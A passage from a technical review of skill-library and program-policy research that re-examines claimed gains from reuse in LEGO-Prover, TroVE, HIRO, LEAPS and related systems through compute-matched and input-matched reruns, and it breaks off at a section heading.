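4. Run other tasks that it should cover and that played no part in writing it. Restrict its stated conditions to the cases where it works. If the agent can act without the library, leave out a candidate whose relevance is doubtful. If the agent can act only through the library, a missing skill costs more, and a doubtful one may be worth keeping.
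5. Run tasks that the agent already solves without the candidate, and count new failures. This takes more tasks than one might expect. If a skill breaks one in twenty of these tasks, a test on 20 of them will miss the problem about 36% of the time, and a test on 60 about 5% of the time.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the whole library installed, and let the agent decide what to open. If it never opens the candidate, rewrite the description or remove the candidate.
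7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every model that will use the library.
8. After acceptance, keep the log of calls and results. Cropper's statistical rule shows that a low chance of reuse can make every single item look worth keeping while the library as a whole slows the learner down. The builder therefore also needs to remove groups of rarely used items at once and measure whether the remaining library does better.

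## Testing whether reuse produced the gain

A library can pass all these checks without contributing to a system's score. Compared with the baselines they beat, systems with a library often also explore differently, make more model calls or use a different update rule, and any of these could explain the gain. To find the cause, a researcher has to remove the differences one at a time.

### Where the gain from hierarchy comes from

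In reinforcement learning, this question came up after many positive results with options. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) tested options systematically on grid worlds. Options helped the learner explore, but only if their designer already knew a lot about the task. Most of the other gains came from experience replay, in which the learner stores its past steps and trains on them again. A learner without options did just as well when it used experience replay.

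Experience replay has since become standard. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) summarise the 2008 result and ask the same question about newer methods. Their tasks use a simulated four-legged robot that moves by applying torque to its joints. The robot must walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor in AntMaze, push a block aside to reach its target in AntPush, and push a small block to a target in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze.

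The best hierarchical method in the comparison was HIRO. Its high-level policy sets a goal every ten steps, which is a position relative to the robot, and a low-level policy learns to reach that position. After 10 million steps of training, hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while flat agents had made almost no progress. There are four common explanations for such a gap:

- Each high-level decision covers many steps, so news of a reward travels back to earlier decisions faster.
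- The robot sticks with one course of action for a while, so it gets further from its starting point than it would by changing direction at every step.
- It is easier to learn the value of "go to that spot" than the value of a set of joint torques.
- Trying random positions is a better way to explore than trying random torques.

Nachum and colleagues first tested the effect of the length of the high-level actions. HIRO normally uses the same interval, ten steps, for collecting data and for updating the high-level policy, so they varied the two separately. For updates, an interval of one step was clearly worse in AntMaze and AntPush, but above one step the length made no consistent difference. For data collection, longer intervals tended to help on every task except AntMaze. But even when HIRO chose a new goal at every step, it often made progress where flat agents had made none, so long actions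 explain only part of the gap.

To separate the effects of learning and exploration, Nachum and colleagues next trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each agent collected its own experience, but 30% of the shadow agent's training data came from HIRO. If hierarchy makes it easier to learn from data, HIRO should stay ahead even though the shadow agent trains on some of the same data. If HIRO's advantage comes from collecting better data, the shadow agent should keep up.

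The shadow agent did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze. It did best with three-step rewards, estimating an action's value from the next three rewards plus the estimated value of the state after them. The value of a reward twelve moves away then reaches the starting point in four rounds of updates instead of twelve. The HIRO data were also essential, since a flat agent with multi-step rewards and only its own data made almost no progress.

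The last experiment asked whether collecting good data requires a hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues built two simpler methods:

- Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy to earn the task's reward and another to reach randomly drifting positions. Every few steps, it picks one of them to control the robot, the reward policy with probability 0.8.
- Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies, all for the task's reward, and picks one at random every few steps.

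Explore & Exploit fell behind HIRO on AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble fell behind on AntPush, but both otherwise performed about as well as HIRO. Both usually did better when a policy stayed in control for several steps. Most of HIRO's advantage therefore came from exploring in long stretches, which fits the theoretical result of Li and colleagues that skills help exploration more than they help learning from experience.

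The two simpler methods still use separate neural networks. In an appendix, Nachum and colleagues merged the networks of each method into one network with several outputs. This made every method worse, especially HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Using separate networks can therefore help even if none of them directs the others, so a flat baseline with a single network differs from a hierarchical agent in more than the hierarchy.

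These experiments don't settle whether reuse helps, because the robot learned each task from scratch, and Nachum and colleagues say they did not evaluate transfer. In the S-shaped maze of Cristea-Platon and colleagues, by contrast, the gain came from a walking policy that the robot had learned earlier. The shadow agent can still be used to test transfer. A researcher can train a flat learner on the data that an agent with a library collects on a new task. If the flat learner does as well, the library helped collect data, but the final policy doesn't need it. SkillS, the robot-arm system that used old skills only to gather experience, worked this way.

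### Counting reuse in two mathematics systems

Language-model libraries raise a similar problem, but the hidden difference is usually the number of model calls. Researchers have examined two mathematics systems most closely.

LEGO-Prover turns a proof written in English into one that the proof checker Isabelle can verify. One group of processes, the prover, suggests lemmas that might help, retrieves similar ones from a library and writes the proof. Another group, the evolver, simultaneously proves the suggested lemmas and revises stored ones. The system gets up to 100 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems. Its developers reported that it solved 50% of the test problems, compared with 39.3% for a baseline without a library, and learned more than 20,000 lemmas.

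TroVE answers questions by writing Python programs. It makes 15 attempts at each question. In five it ignores the library, in five it writes a new helper function, and in five it uses a stored function. It then chooses the most common answer.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked how often these systems reused what they had stored. For LEGO-Prover, they used its developers' released logs, which cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. The prover's instructions for these attempts included only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library. Only one of these lemmas occurred word for word in two solutions. In case the prover had edited the text, they also searched for each lemma's name alone, and found six lemmas that occurred in two solutions and none that occurred in three.

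TroVE had no released logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. It learned 15 functions, and none in four of the seven subjects. Correct solutions reused a stored function three times (`is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once).

A library could also help indirectly, for example if the model learns from a stored lemma without copying it. To test for any such effect, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each theorem in LEGO-Prover its own lemma store, so the system could still propose, prove and retry lemmas but could not share them between problems. On 12 problems, with 50 attempts each and two runs, this version solved one problem fewer than the original. One problem in 12 is about eight percentage points, so the test is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With only 12 problems, a library also has less chance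 to be useful.

The test of TroVE was larger. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced the five attempts that use the library with three more that ignore it and two more that write a new function, so the total was still 15. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over five runs:

| Subject | TroVE | TroVE without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and probability | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| Geometry | 5.8 | 5.0 |
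| Intermediate algebra | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| Number theory | 25.8 | 29.0 |

The version without reuse did better in three of the four subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in counting and number theory. In geometry, where TroVE did slightly better, its library contained only import statements for standard Python packages.

### Matching the number of attempts

TroVE's developers reported a score of 20% on MATH, compared with 12% for a baseline that writes programs directly. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found that the reported baseline score was close to what the model achieves with a single attempt. With 15 attempts and a majority vote, the same baseline reached 24%.

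They also found an error in TroVE's code that had lowered its score. In the published description, TroVE selects the most common of all 15 answers, but the code first selected the most common answer in each group of five and then held a vote among the three winners. Suppose each group contains the correct answer twice and a wrong answer three times, with a different wrong answer in each group. The correct answer then loses in every group, although it would win a vote over all 15 answers by six to three. Correcting this raised TroVE's score in their reproduction from 22% to 25%.

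The comparison between the baseline and the corrected version of TroVE was close at every budget:

| Attempts per question | Baseline | TroVE, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | not possible |
| 3 | 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 21% | 22% |
| 9 | 23% | 24% |
| 12 | 23% | 25% |
| 15 | 24% | 25% |

The one-point lead at 15 attempts was not significant. TroVE's three kinds of instruction produced more varied answers, with 5.5 different answers per question compared with 4.8, but variety helps only if the system can pick out the correct answer. With a perfect judge choosing among the answers, TroVE would have scored 44% and the baseline 43%. The method of choosing therefore accounted for 19 points and the library for about one.

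With the same number of attempts, the baseline took 84 hours for the whole set and TroVE took 148, partly because the baseline can make all 15 attempts at once. The experiment used only one model, CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters, which the original study also used.

### Three systems at equal cost

Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, extended these tests to more models and a third system, AgentOptimizer. They measured cost by the price of the input and output tokens or, for open-weight models, by the total number of tokens.

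For LEGO-Prover, the baseline was Draft-Sketch-Prove, which has a model write the formal proof directly. One attempt by LEGO-Prover costs 6 to 14 times as much, mainly because the evolver runs more than twice as many processes as the prover, and a comparison by number of attempts leaves this out. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, first with equal numbers of attempts and then with LEGO-Prover cut back to roughly the baseline's cost:

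| Model | Share of test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2 | 29.0 | 15.7 |

LEGO-Prover beat the baseline with four of the five models when both had the same number of attempts, but when both had the same cost, it clearly did so only with Llama 3.1. Reducing LEGO-Prover's attempts to equalize cost might be unfair, since a library may need time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tried giving the baseline more attempts. The baseline then usually matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout the run. For o3-mini, they could not afford to give the baseline a comparable budget.

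Llama 3.1 was the exception again. The extra budget closed more than half of the gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems and changed nothing else. This version solved 30.9% of the full test set, compared with 29.0% for the original, a difference within the variation between runs. So LEGO-Prover did help Llama 3.1, but not by reusing lemmas across problems. The researchers suggest that Llama 3.1 may be better at refining a proof than at writing one from scratch, though they did not test this.

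The study also distinguishes between using a lemma and reusing it. For a lemma $L$ and a proof $P$, it measures

$$\text{soft use}(L, P) = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } L \text{ and } P}{\text{length of } L}$$

If 48 of a lemma's 50 words appear in the proof in the same order, the score is 0.96. One lemma with this score stated that

$$\prod_{k<n} \left(2^{2^k} + 3^{2^k}\right) = 3^{2^n} - 2^{2^n}$$

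The prover copied it almost exactly into one proof, but it is hard to imagine a second problem that needs it. The prover often drew heavily on a lemma in a single proof, but almost no lemma had high scores in two. An earlier version of the work, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), reports only one lemma whose name appeared in two of the GPT-4o-mini proofs, and it belonged to a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic corrections had replaced.

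TroVE did reuse functions in the 2026 study, especially on questions about tables. On one set of table problems, CodeLlama gave 7,546 correct answers in the attempts that had to use the library, and one function that adds up a total cost was reused 2,716 times. But most of the functions were trivial, and some were wrong. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues picked three at random, and one of them, `is_cube`, checks whether $x^3 = x$, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1.

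Frequent reuse didn't make TroVE better. Across three sets of table questions and two models, the baseline with 15 attempts scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.9 points. On MATH, TroVE scored higher in five of 14 comparisons, by at most five points. A high reuse count therefore shows that the library was used, but not that it raised the score.

Of the three libraries, AgentOptimizer's looked the most useful. It develops Python tools on training problems and then offers them to the model on test problems. One tool computes the volume and surface area of a cone. However, AgentOptimizer did no better than an agent that had only a Python interpreter. With GPT-4o, it solved 64.2% of the geometry problems for $11.22, while the simpler agent solved 66.3% for $1.28. Most of the extra cost was for training, which a builder could spread over many later tasks. But using the tools also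 typically added 17% to 40% to the cost of each test problem, so the training could never pay for itself in this case.

### Stronger models and better-suited tasks

The most obvious objection to these tests is that they used weak models. Much of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strongest models tested, GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, and writing a function general enough to reuse is harder than solving one problem.

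Another reply is that the questions leave little for a learned library to add. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its problems are too varied for a library of Python functions, and that standard packages already cover most of what they have in common. SymPy, for instance, has a function that tests whether a number is prime. Library learning might have helped EC2, the predecessor of DreamCoder, so much because EC2 searched for programs starting from a small language, whereas a language model that writes Python starts with a huge library it can already use. But this reply is weaker for table questions, where TroVE found plenty to reuse and still performed worse.

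Berlot-Attwell and colleagues say that their results don't rule out library learning with language models. At least one newer system, EvoLib, seems to keep its advantage when compute is equal. EvoLib adds one or two model calls per round to score and maintain its library, but *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) reports that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, it kept its lead over methods that only make more attempts at every budget tested. This answers the objection about unequal compute, but comparing results across budgets can't by itself show that the lead came from reuse across problems.

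Newer agents also call their skills more often than LEGO-Prover used its lemmas, although the studies count in different ways:

- *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.3-Codex as each built up skills over a series of tasks in five domains. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library and called its skills more often in later tasks. GPT-4o stored more skills, many of them narrow, and used them less.
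- *SkillAny* (2026) reports that a web agent running on GPT-4.1 called a retrieved skill in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website. The figure is an average of each task's percentage. If one task has a skill call in one of two steps and another has two in twenty, the result is 30%, although only 14% of all steps were skill calls.
- *SkillCraft* (2026) found that agents called skills 2.3 to 3.0 times on easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times on hard ones. On the hard tasks, skills reduced the number of tokens by 77% to 78% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. The hard tasks repeat the same combinations of tool calls more often by design, so the benchmark shows how well agents exploit repetition that is known to be there.
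- *Skill-Pro* (2026) reports more reuse than other memory methods on the tasks where an agent learned its skills, on different or harder tasks, and when another model used them.

These results make it unlikely that the near-zero reuse in LEGO-Prover is typical of current agents. They also support the view that stronger models write more general skills. But TroVE's results on tables show that frequent library calls can coincide with lower scores, so these reuse counts can't replace a comparison with runs that don't use the library.

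### What a comparison estimates

Even a careful comparison can measure something other than what a builder wants to know. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews evaluations of tools and skills and separates five things a study can measure: which skills the agent can see, which ones the system retrieves, which ones the agent loads, whether it follows them, and whether the task succeeds. A result for one of these doesn't establish the next. For example, a skill's description can change what an agent does even if the agent never opens the skill.

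An agent may also never open a relevant skill. *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out that a coding agent decides whether to load a skill from its name and description alone, and that solving the task doesn't prove that it used the skill. If a task needs four skills and the agent opens each independently with probability 0.6, it opens all four only about 13% of the time. If a comparison shows no effect, the skills may be useless, or the agent may have rarely read them.

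Zhang also distinguishes between the total effect of adding a library and its effect at a fixed budget. The total effect includes any extra computation, so it is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use a finished system as it is. The gain from curated skills in *SkillsBench*, for instance, is the total effect of supplying skills made for each task. A claim that reuse is efficient needs a comparison at a fixed budget. Zhang describes a study in which Hajimiri and colleagues gave a web agent without a library 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened the page descriptions it read. Averaged over four websites and three models, this agent matched or beat three methods that learn from earlier tasks, and it often used fewer tokens. Most of its improvement in success came from the extra steps.

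Looking only at the runs in which the agent used a skill can show an effect where there is none. Suppose a useless skill leaves the success rate at 50%, and the agent opens it only in runs that are already going well. All the runs with the skill succeed, while half of the runs without a library do, so the skill seems to add 50 points. If the agent opens it only after getting stuck, the same skill seems to do harm. Running each task once with the library and once without doesn't solve this, because the agent decides whether to open the skill after the run has started. The researcher has to compare all the runs with the library to all the runs without it, or choose at random whether the agent gets to load the skill.

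Random variation also affects counts of tasks that a library makes worse. If two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each runs once, the second will seem worse than the first on about 25% of tasks. With three runs each, it will have fewer successes on about 34% of tasks. Adding more tasks makes these percentages more stable but doesn't reduce them to zero. Running the system without a library twice, and counting the tasks on which the second run does worse, gives a baseline for this variation. Only losses beyond that baseline are evidence of harm.

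To find the effect of a skill, a researcher has to run the agent again without it. Deleting the skill's call from a log and leaving the rest of the run unchanged isn't enough, because a skill that changes one action can also change the actions that follow. Zhang reports an experiment by Gonuguntla in which switching to a different model partway through a coding task changed 61% to 94% of the later actions.

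### An order for the tests

The order matters because a gain that disappears at equal cost needs no further explanation.

1. **Match the compute.** Give the system without a library the same budget in tokens or money, including what the other system spends on writing, testing and retrieving skills. Use the same method for choosing among answers, and report scores at several budgets. If building the library is a one-off cost, state how many tasks share it. Report running time as well, since TroVE took almost twice as long as its baseline with the same number of calls.
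2. **Count reuse.** From the logs of correct solutions, count how often the system used something that it had learned on a different task. Keep this separate from how often it saw a skill, opened it, or used it only on the task that produced it. If the count is near zero, the gain probably comes from something else. If it is high, check whether the functions do anything that the model couldn't write in one line.
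3. **Remove only the sharing between tasks.** Give each task its own empty library and leave everything else in place, including the steps that write helper functions, retry and vote. Removing the whole library component also removes these steps, and they may be what helped. Run every version several times on the full set of tasks, because a library needs enough tasks to grow and a dozen problems can't reveal a small effect.
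4. **Train a flat learner on the same data.** In reinforcement learning, give it the experience that the agent with the library collected, multi-step rewards, and separate networks if the other agent has them. If it catches up, the library helped with exploration only. For language-model agents, a rough equivalent is to supply the records of earlier solutions without extracting any skills from them. If this works as well, the extraction step adds nothing.
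5. **Test on new tasks that are known to share parts.** Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest building an artificial set of tasks from a known library, so that the researcher knows in advance which functions a good system should find. Hold some of these tasks back for testing, and add others that share nothing. A system that gains nothing on the held-back tasks can't reuse what it learns. If it gains there but not on the builder's own tasks, those tasks probably have too little in common to repay a library.

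## Testing sub-program policies in conditions unlike training

A library can pass every test for reuse and still fail when conditions change. Programs have a reputation for handling such changes well, because a loop like the one in `walk_to_next_door` doesn't depend on the size of the room. Several experiments between 2018 and 2021 seemed to confirm this, as programs kept working on tracks and maps where neural policies failed completely, but a 2025 rerun found that much of the gap came from the inputs and rewards the networks had received.

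### A racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. At every step, the driver reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and the acceleration. The programs switch between PID controllers, which are simple formulas that push a reading towards a target. A PID controller adds up three corrections: one for the current gap, one for the gaps of the last few steps, and one for how fast the reading is changing. In words, one of the acceleration programs is:

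```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, target = 0.44
otherwise, target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 × (target − engine speed)
              + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps)
              + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed)
```

The search method, NDPS, first trains a neural network to drive and then looks for a program that imitates it. After each round, the best program so far drives a lap, and NDPS records what the network would have done in every situation the program encountered. Without these extra situations, or without a template that limits the search to PID programs, NDPS found no program that could finish a lap in twelve hours of searching.

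The programs were slower than the network on the training tracks, with laps of 1:02 against 0:54 on an easy track and 2:39 against 1:50 on a harder one. But the programs finished all four unseen tracks, while the network crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

It is less clear that switching between controllers mattered. A version with no conditions, and so only one controller, was 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easy track and about 6 seconds slower on the harder one. Verma and colleagues did not run this version on the unseen tracks. In the program above, the two branches use the same three weights and differ only in the target.

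### A robot on a grid

Karel is a simulated robot that can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. It can check whether the cells in front of it and to either side are free, and whether there is a marker in its own cell. To climb a staircase to a marker, it needs only a short loop:

```
while there is no marker here
    turn left, move, turn right, move
```

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, presented LEAPS, which finds such programs from rewards alone. It works in two stages:

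1. LEAPS generates 50,000 random programs and trains a network to turn each one into a list of numbers and back again. The training pushes programs that behave alike towards similar lists.
2. For a new task, it draws a batch of lists, turns them into programs, runs these, and draws the next batch from around the ones that earned the most reward.

The first stage happens only once, so every task reuses the same space of programs. LEAPS matched or beat all the other methods on five of the six tasks on small maps. It lost on Harvester, where the robot has to clear a marker from every cell, because the program this task needs is longer and more complex than most of the random programs.

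Two of the other methods also reused earlier learning, and both did badly. Training a network on one Karel task and then fine-tuning it on another worked no better than starting from scratch. A hierarchical agent learned its low-level policy from the action sequences that the random programs had produced, and it scored at most 0.19 on every task except the maze. LEAPS learned from the same programs, but the agent's training data left out their loops and conditions.

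The test outside the training range used 100 × 100 versions of the staircase and the maze. The programs learned on small maps scored 1.00 on both. A recurrent network (one with an internal memory) that received the same checks as the programs scored 0.00 on the staircase and 0.04 on the maze. A network that read the whole map scored 0.00 on both, but Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it from scratch because its input had changed size. Its scores therefore measure how hard it is to learn on a huge map rather than transfer.

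### A car in a tight parking space

The third system writes a policy as a state machine, a set of modes with rules for switching between them. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, used it to get a car out of a space between two parked cars:

```
mode 1:  drive forward, steering left
         if the car in front is closer than 0.31, go to mode 2
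         if the way out is clear, go to mode 3
mode 2:  drive backward, steering right
         if the car behind is closer than 0.33, go to mode 1
mode 3:  drive forward, steering right, until parallel to the lane
```

In a tighter space, the machine repeats modes 1 and 2 more times, with no preset number of repeats. Learning such a machine directly from rewards worked badly, so the method alternates between two steps. A "teacher" finds a good fixed sequence of movements for each of several starting positions, and a "student" fits one state machine to all the sequences. The teacher then looks for new sequences that earn a high reward and resemble what the student can express.

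Inala and colleagues tested policies on six control problems under harder conditions than in training, such as narrower parking spaces or a longer obstacle course for a drone. The state machines succeeded in every run on four problems and crashed in some runs on the other two, always near the end of the course. Neural policies mostly did well in training but poorly in the harder conditions. But the results are for the best of five training runs, chosen by training score, and no state machine needed more than four modes.

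### Chaining short programs

LEAPS can't generate programs much longer than the random ones it learned from. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) adds a high-level policy that chains several short programs. This system, HPRL, picks a point in the program space, runs the corresponding program until it ends or has taken 100 actions, then picks the next one based on the new situation. Each program works like an option. The high-level policy receives reward after each program instead of once at the end, so it can learn which program earned the reward.

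HPRL also used a better set of random programs, with a million examples and without those that repeat or undo their own actions. To separate the two changes, Liu and colleagues also trained LEAPS on the new set:

| Task | LEAPS | LEAPS, new program set | HPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
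| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Snake | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Chaining solved the first four tasks, which come from the original set, though on Harvester the better programs alone account for about two thirds of the gain. On the last four, which Liu and colleagues designed to be harder, chaining added at most 0.08. HPRL also imitated long programs better than LEAPS, but neither did it well. When the target program had 100 symbols, the behaviour match was 26% for HPRL and 13% for LEAPS.

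These scores are for small maps. LEAPS succeeded on 100 × 100 maps, but HPRL may not, because its high-level policy is a neural network that reads the map. Only the programs it calls have the property that made the staircase loop independent of map size.

### The same comparisons with different networks

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained new neural policies for the three tasks. They work on programmatic policies themselves, and one of them co-developed the method described earlier for extracting options from neural networks.

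For the racing car, they suspected that the programs did well on new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward at each step is

$$\beta\, v\cos\theta \;-\; |v\sin\theta| \;-\; v\,|d|$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. For a car on the centre line, going faster then raises the reward as long as the car points less than 45° away from the track. Rajabpour and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which lowers this limit to about 27°, and trained the same kind of network again. The table gives average lap times, and the last column counts only networks that had learned the training track:

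| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy track (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

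Changing one number in the reward turned a driver that always crashed on new tracks into one that usually finished. The cautious networks trained on Aalborg were also faster than the program on all three tracks in their group.

The percentages leave out the networks that failed to learn their training track, though. Only 13 of 30 networks learned the easy track and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so about 30% of all the networks could drive the unseen tracks. The 100% for Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen comes from only four networks, and all four would succeed about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 47%. The figures for the program and the original network come from the 2018 experiments, with three runs each. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that a program optimised for speed as thoroughly as the network would crash on new tracks too, but they did not test this.

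### A small network with few inputs

For Karel, they changed the inputs. Their network received only the robot's local checks and its own last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase and one going down it can get the same answers from every check. The network had a single small hidden layer of 32 units and no internal memory:

| Task | LEAPS, small map | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Recurrent network, 100 × 100 | Small network, small map | Small network, 100 × 100 |
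|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The small network kept a perfect score on four of the five tasks, while LEAPS did so on two. Both failed on the large version of Harvester. The time limit there was 10,000 steps for nearly 10,000 markers, and each marker takes at least a move and a pick-up, so even a perfect policy could have scored only about 0.5.

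Fewer inputs were not enough by themselves. The recurrent network received the same checks as LEAPS but had trouble learning even some of the small maps. The small network also benefited from careful tuning, in which Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best training scores.

Such a network can cope with any map size because its behaviour is a table whose rows can't depend on how big the map is. The table has only 80 rows, one for each combination of the four yes-or-no facts from the checks and the five possible last actions. The staircase loop works on a large map for the same reason. Both ignore everything that changes with size, and a policy doesn't have to be a program to do that.

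### Parking again

On the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the original method and 15 neural policies with DQN, a standard learning algorithm. They tested each on 100 starting positions with the same range of gaps as in training and on 100 with narrower gaps:

| | State machines | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
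| Solved all 100 positions, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 positions, narrower gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Which form did better depends on the measure. Average success on narrower gaps was about the same for both. The state machines' success fell much less between training and test, but it also started much lower. The strongest evidence for state machines is in the last two rows. Both machines that mastered the training gaps also mastered the narrower ones, while none of the six neural policies that mastered the training gaps did. Keeping only policies with perfect training scores would therefore select state machines that work on narrower gaps and networks that fail on them, though two machines is a small sample.

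If 2 runs in 30 succeed, the best of five runs will succeed only about 29% of the time. The original 2020 experiment may have been lucky, or the rerun may have differed in some way that made learning harder.

The three reruns suggest that some of the benefit earlier comparisons credited to the program form came from slower driving and fewer inputs. An experimenter can check for this by giving the network its own last action along with exactly the inputs the program reads, and by trying more than one reward. Matching inputs matters as much here as matching compute does in comparisons of language-model libraries.

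The reruns did not test every advantage of programs. In the 2018 racing experiments, when two important sensors each failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easy track, while the network crashed after 21 metres. People can also repair programs. When Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to edit imperfect Karel programs for three tasks, three edits raised the average reward by 97%.

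### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual tests are too easy to reveal any advantage programs have. They propose tasks that need data structures neural networks struggle to learn, such as stacks, which return the most recently stored item first, and queues, which return the oldest first.

One example is a maze with corridors two cells wide. In the standard Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it and can get out by following the wall on its right, which takes no memory. In the wider maze, it can lose contact with the walls and has to remember where it has been. A recurrent network trained on 20 × 20 mazes scored 0.09 on them and 0.11 on 100 × 100 mazes. FunSearch, a method in which a language model proposes programs and improves on the best ones, produced breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This algorithm uses a queue to explore a maze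 in order of distance from the start, and it scored 1.00 at both sizes.

The comparison breaks the rule that the reruns support, because the winning program read the positions of all the walls and the goal, while the network received information only about nearby cells. The program could therefore plan the whole route before the robot moved. The network also failed on the training mazes, so the experiment can't show how well it would have transferred. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm and was almost certainly in the language model's training data. Rajabpour and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. A better test would give both policies the same local view and let the program build its own map.

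### A network that calls stored programs

The racing and parking programs are small and contain no named parts that call each other. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) offers a stronger case for called sub-programs. Its system, NPI, is a recurrent network with a memory that holds one entry for each program. At each step, the network outputs whether to stop the current program, which program to call next, and what arguments to pass. When it calls a program, the system saves the network's internal state on a stack and starts the new program with a blank state. When that program ends, the system restores the caller's state and continues.

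For addition, NPI works on a scratch pad with one row for each of the two numbers, one for the carried digits and one for the answer. `ADD` calls `ADD1` to add one column, then `LSHIFT` to move one column to the left, and repeats. NPI trains on records of every call in many worked examples, so it doesn't have to discover the division into sub-programs itself.

After training on lists of 2 to 20 numbers, NPI could sort lists of up to about 60, while a flat recurrent network trained on the same lists failed beyond 25. On lists of 60 or more, NPI's pointers moved the wrong number of steps as they swept across the list. To sort lists of exactly 20 numbers almost perfectly, NPI needed 8 training examples and the flat network needed more than 250.

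NPI was trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits and was correct at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. A flat network that read one number after the other failed even at 20 digits. But when Reed and de Freitas lined up the digits and had the network write each digit of the answer right after reading its column, it worked up to just over 2,000 digits. Most of the difference came from presenting the problem so that each step needs only nearby digits. The Karel reruns suggest the same. NPI's sub-programs gave it a further advantage because they taught it to move its own pointers to the right digits.

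Reed and de Freitas also tested reuse directly by freezing the trained NPI network and adding two new entries to its memory, one for finding the largest number in a list and one for moving to the end of a list. The first calls the existing sorting program, then the second new entry. NPI learned the new task perfectly on lists of five numbers, and its scores on the old tasks did not change. A new entry could still do harm if an old program called it by mistake. To avoid this, they suggest either training on the old programs' records as well or preventing old programs from calling newer ones.

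### Why recursion makes long inputs checkable

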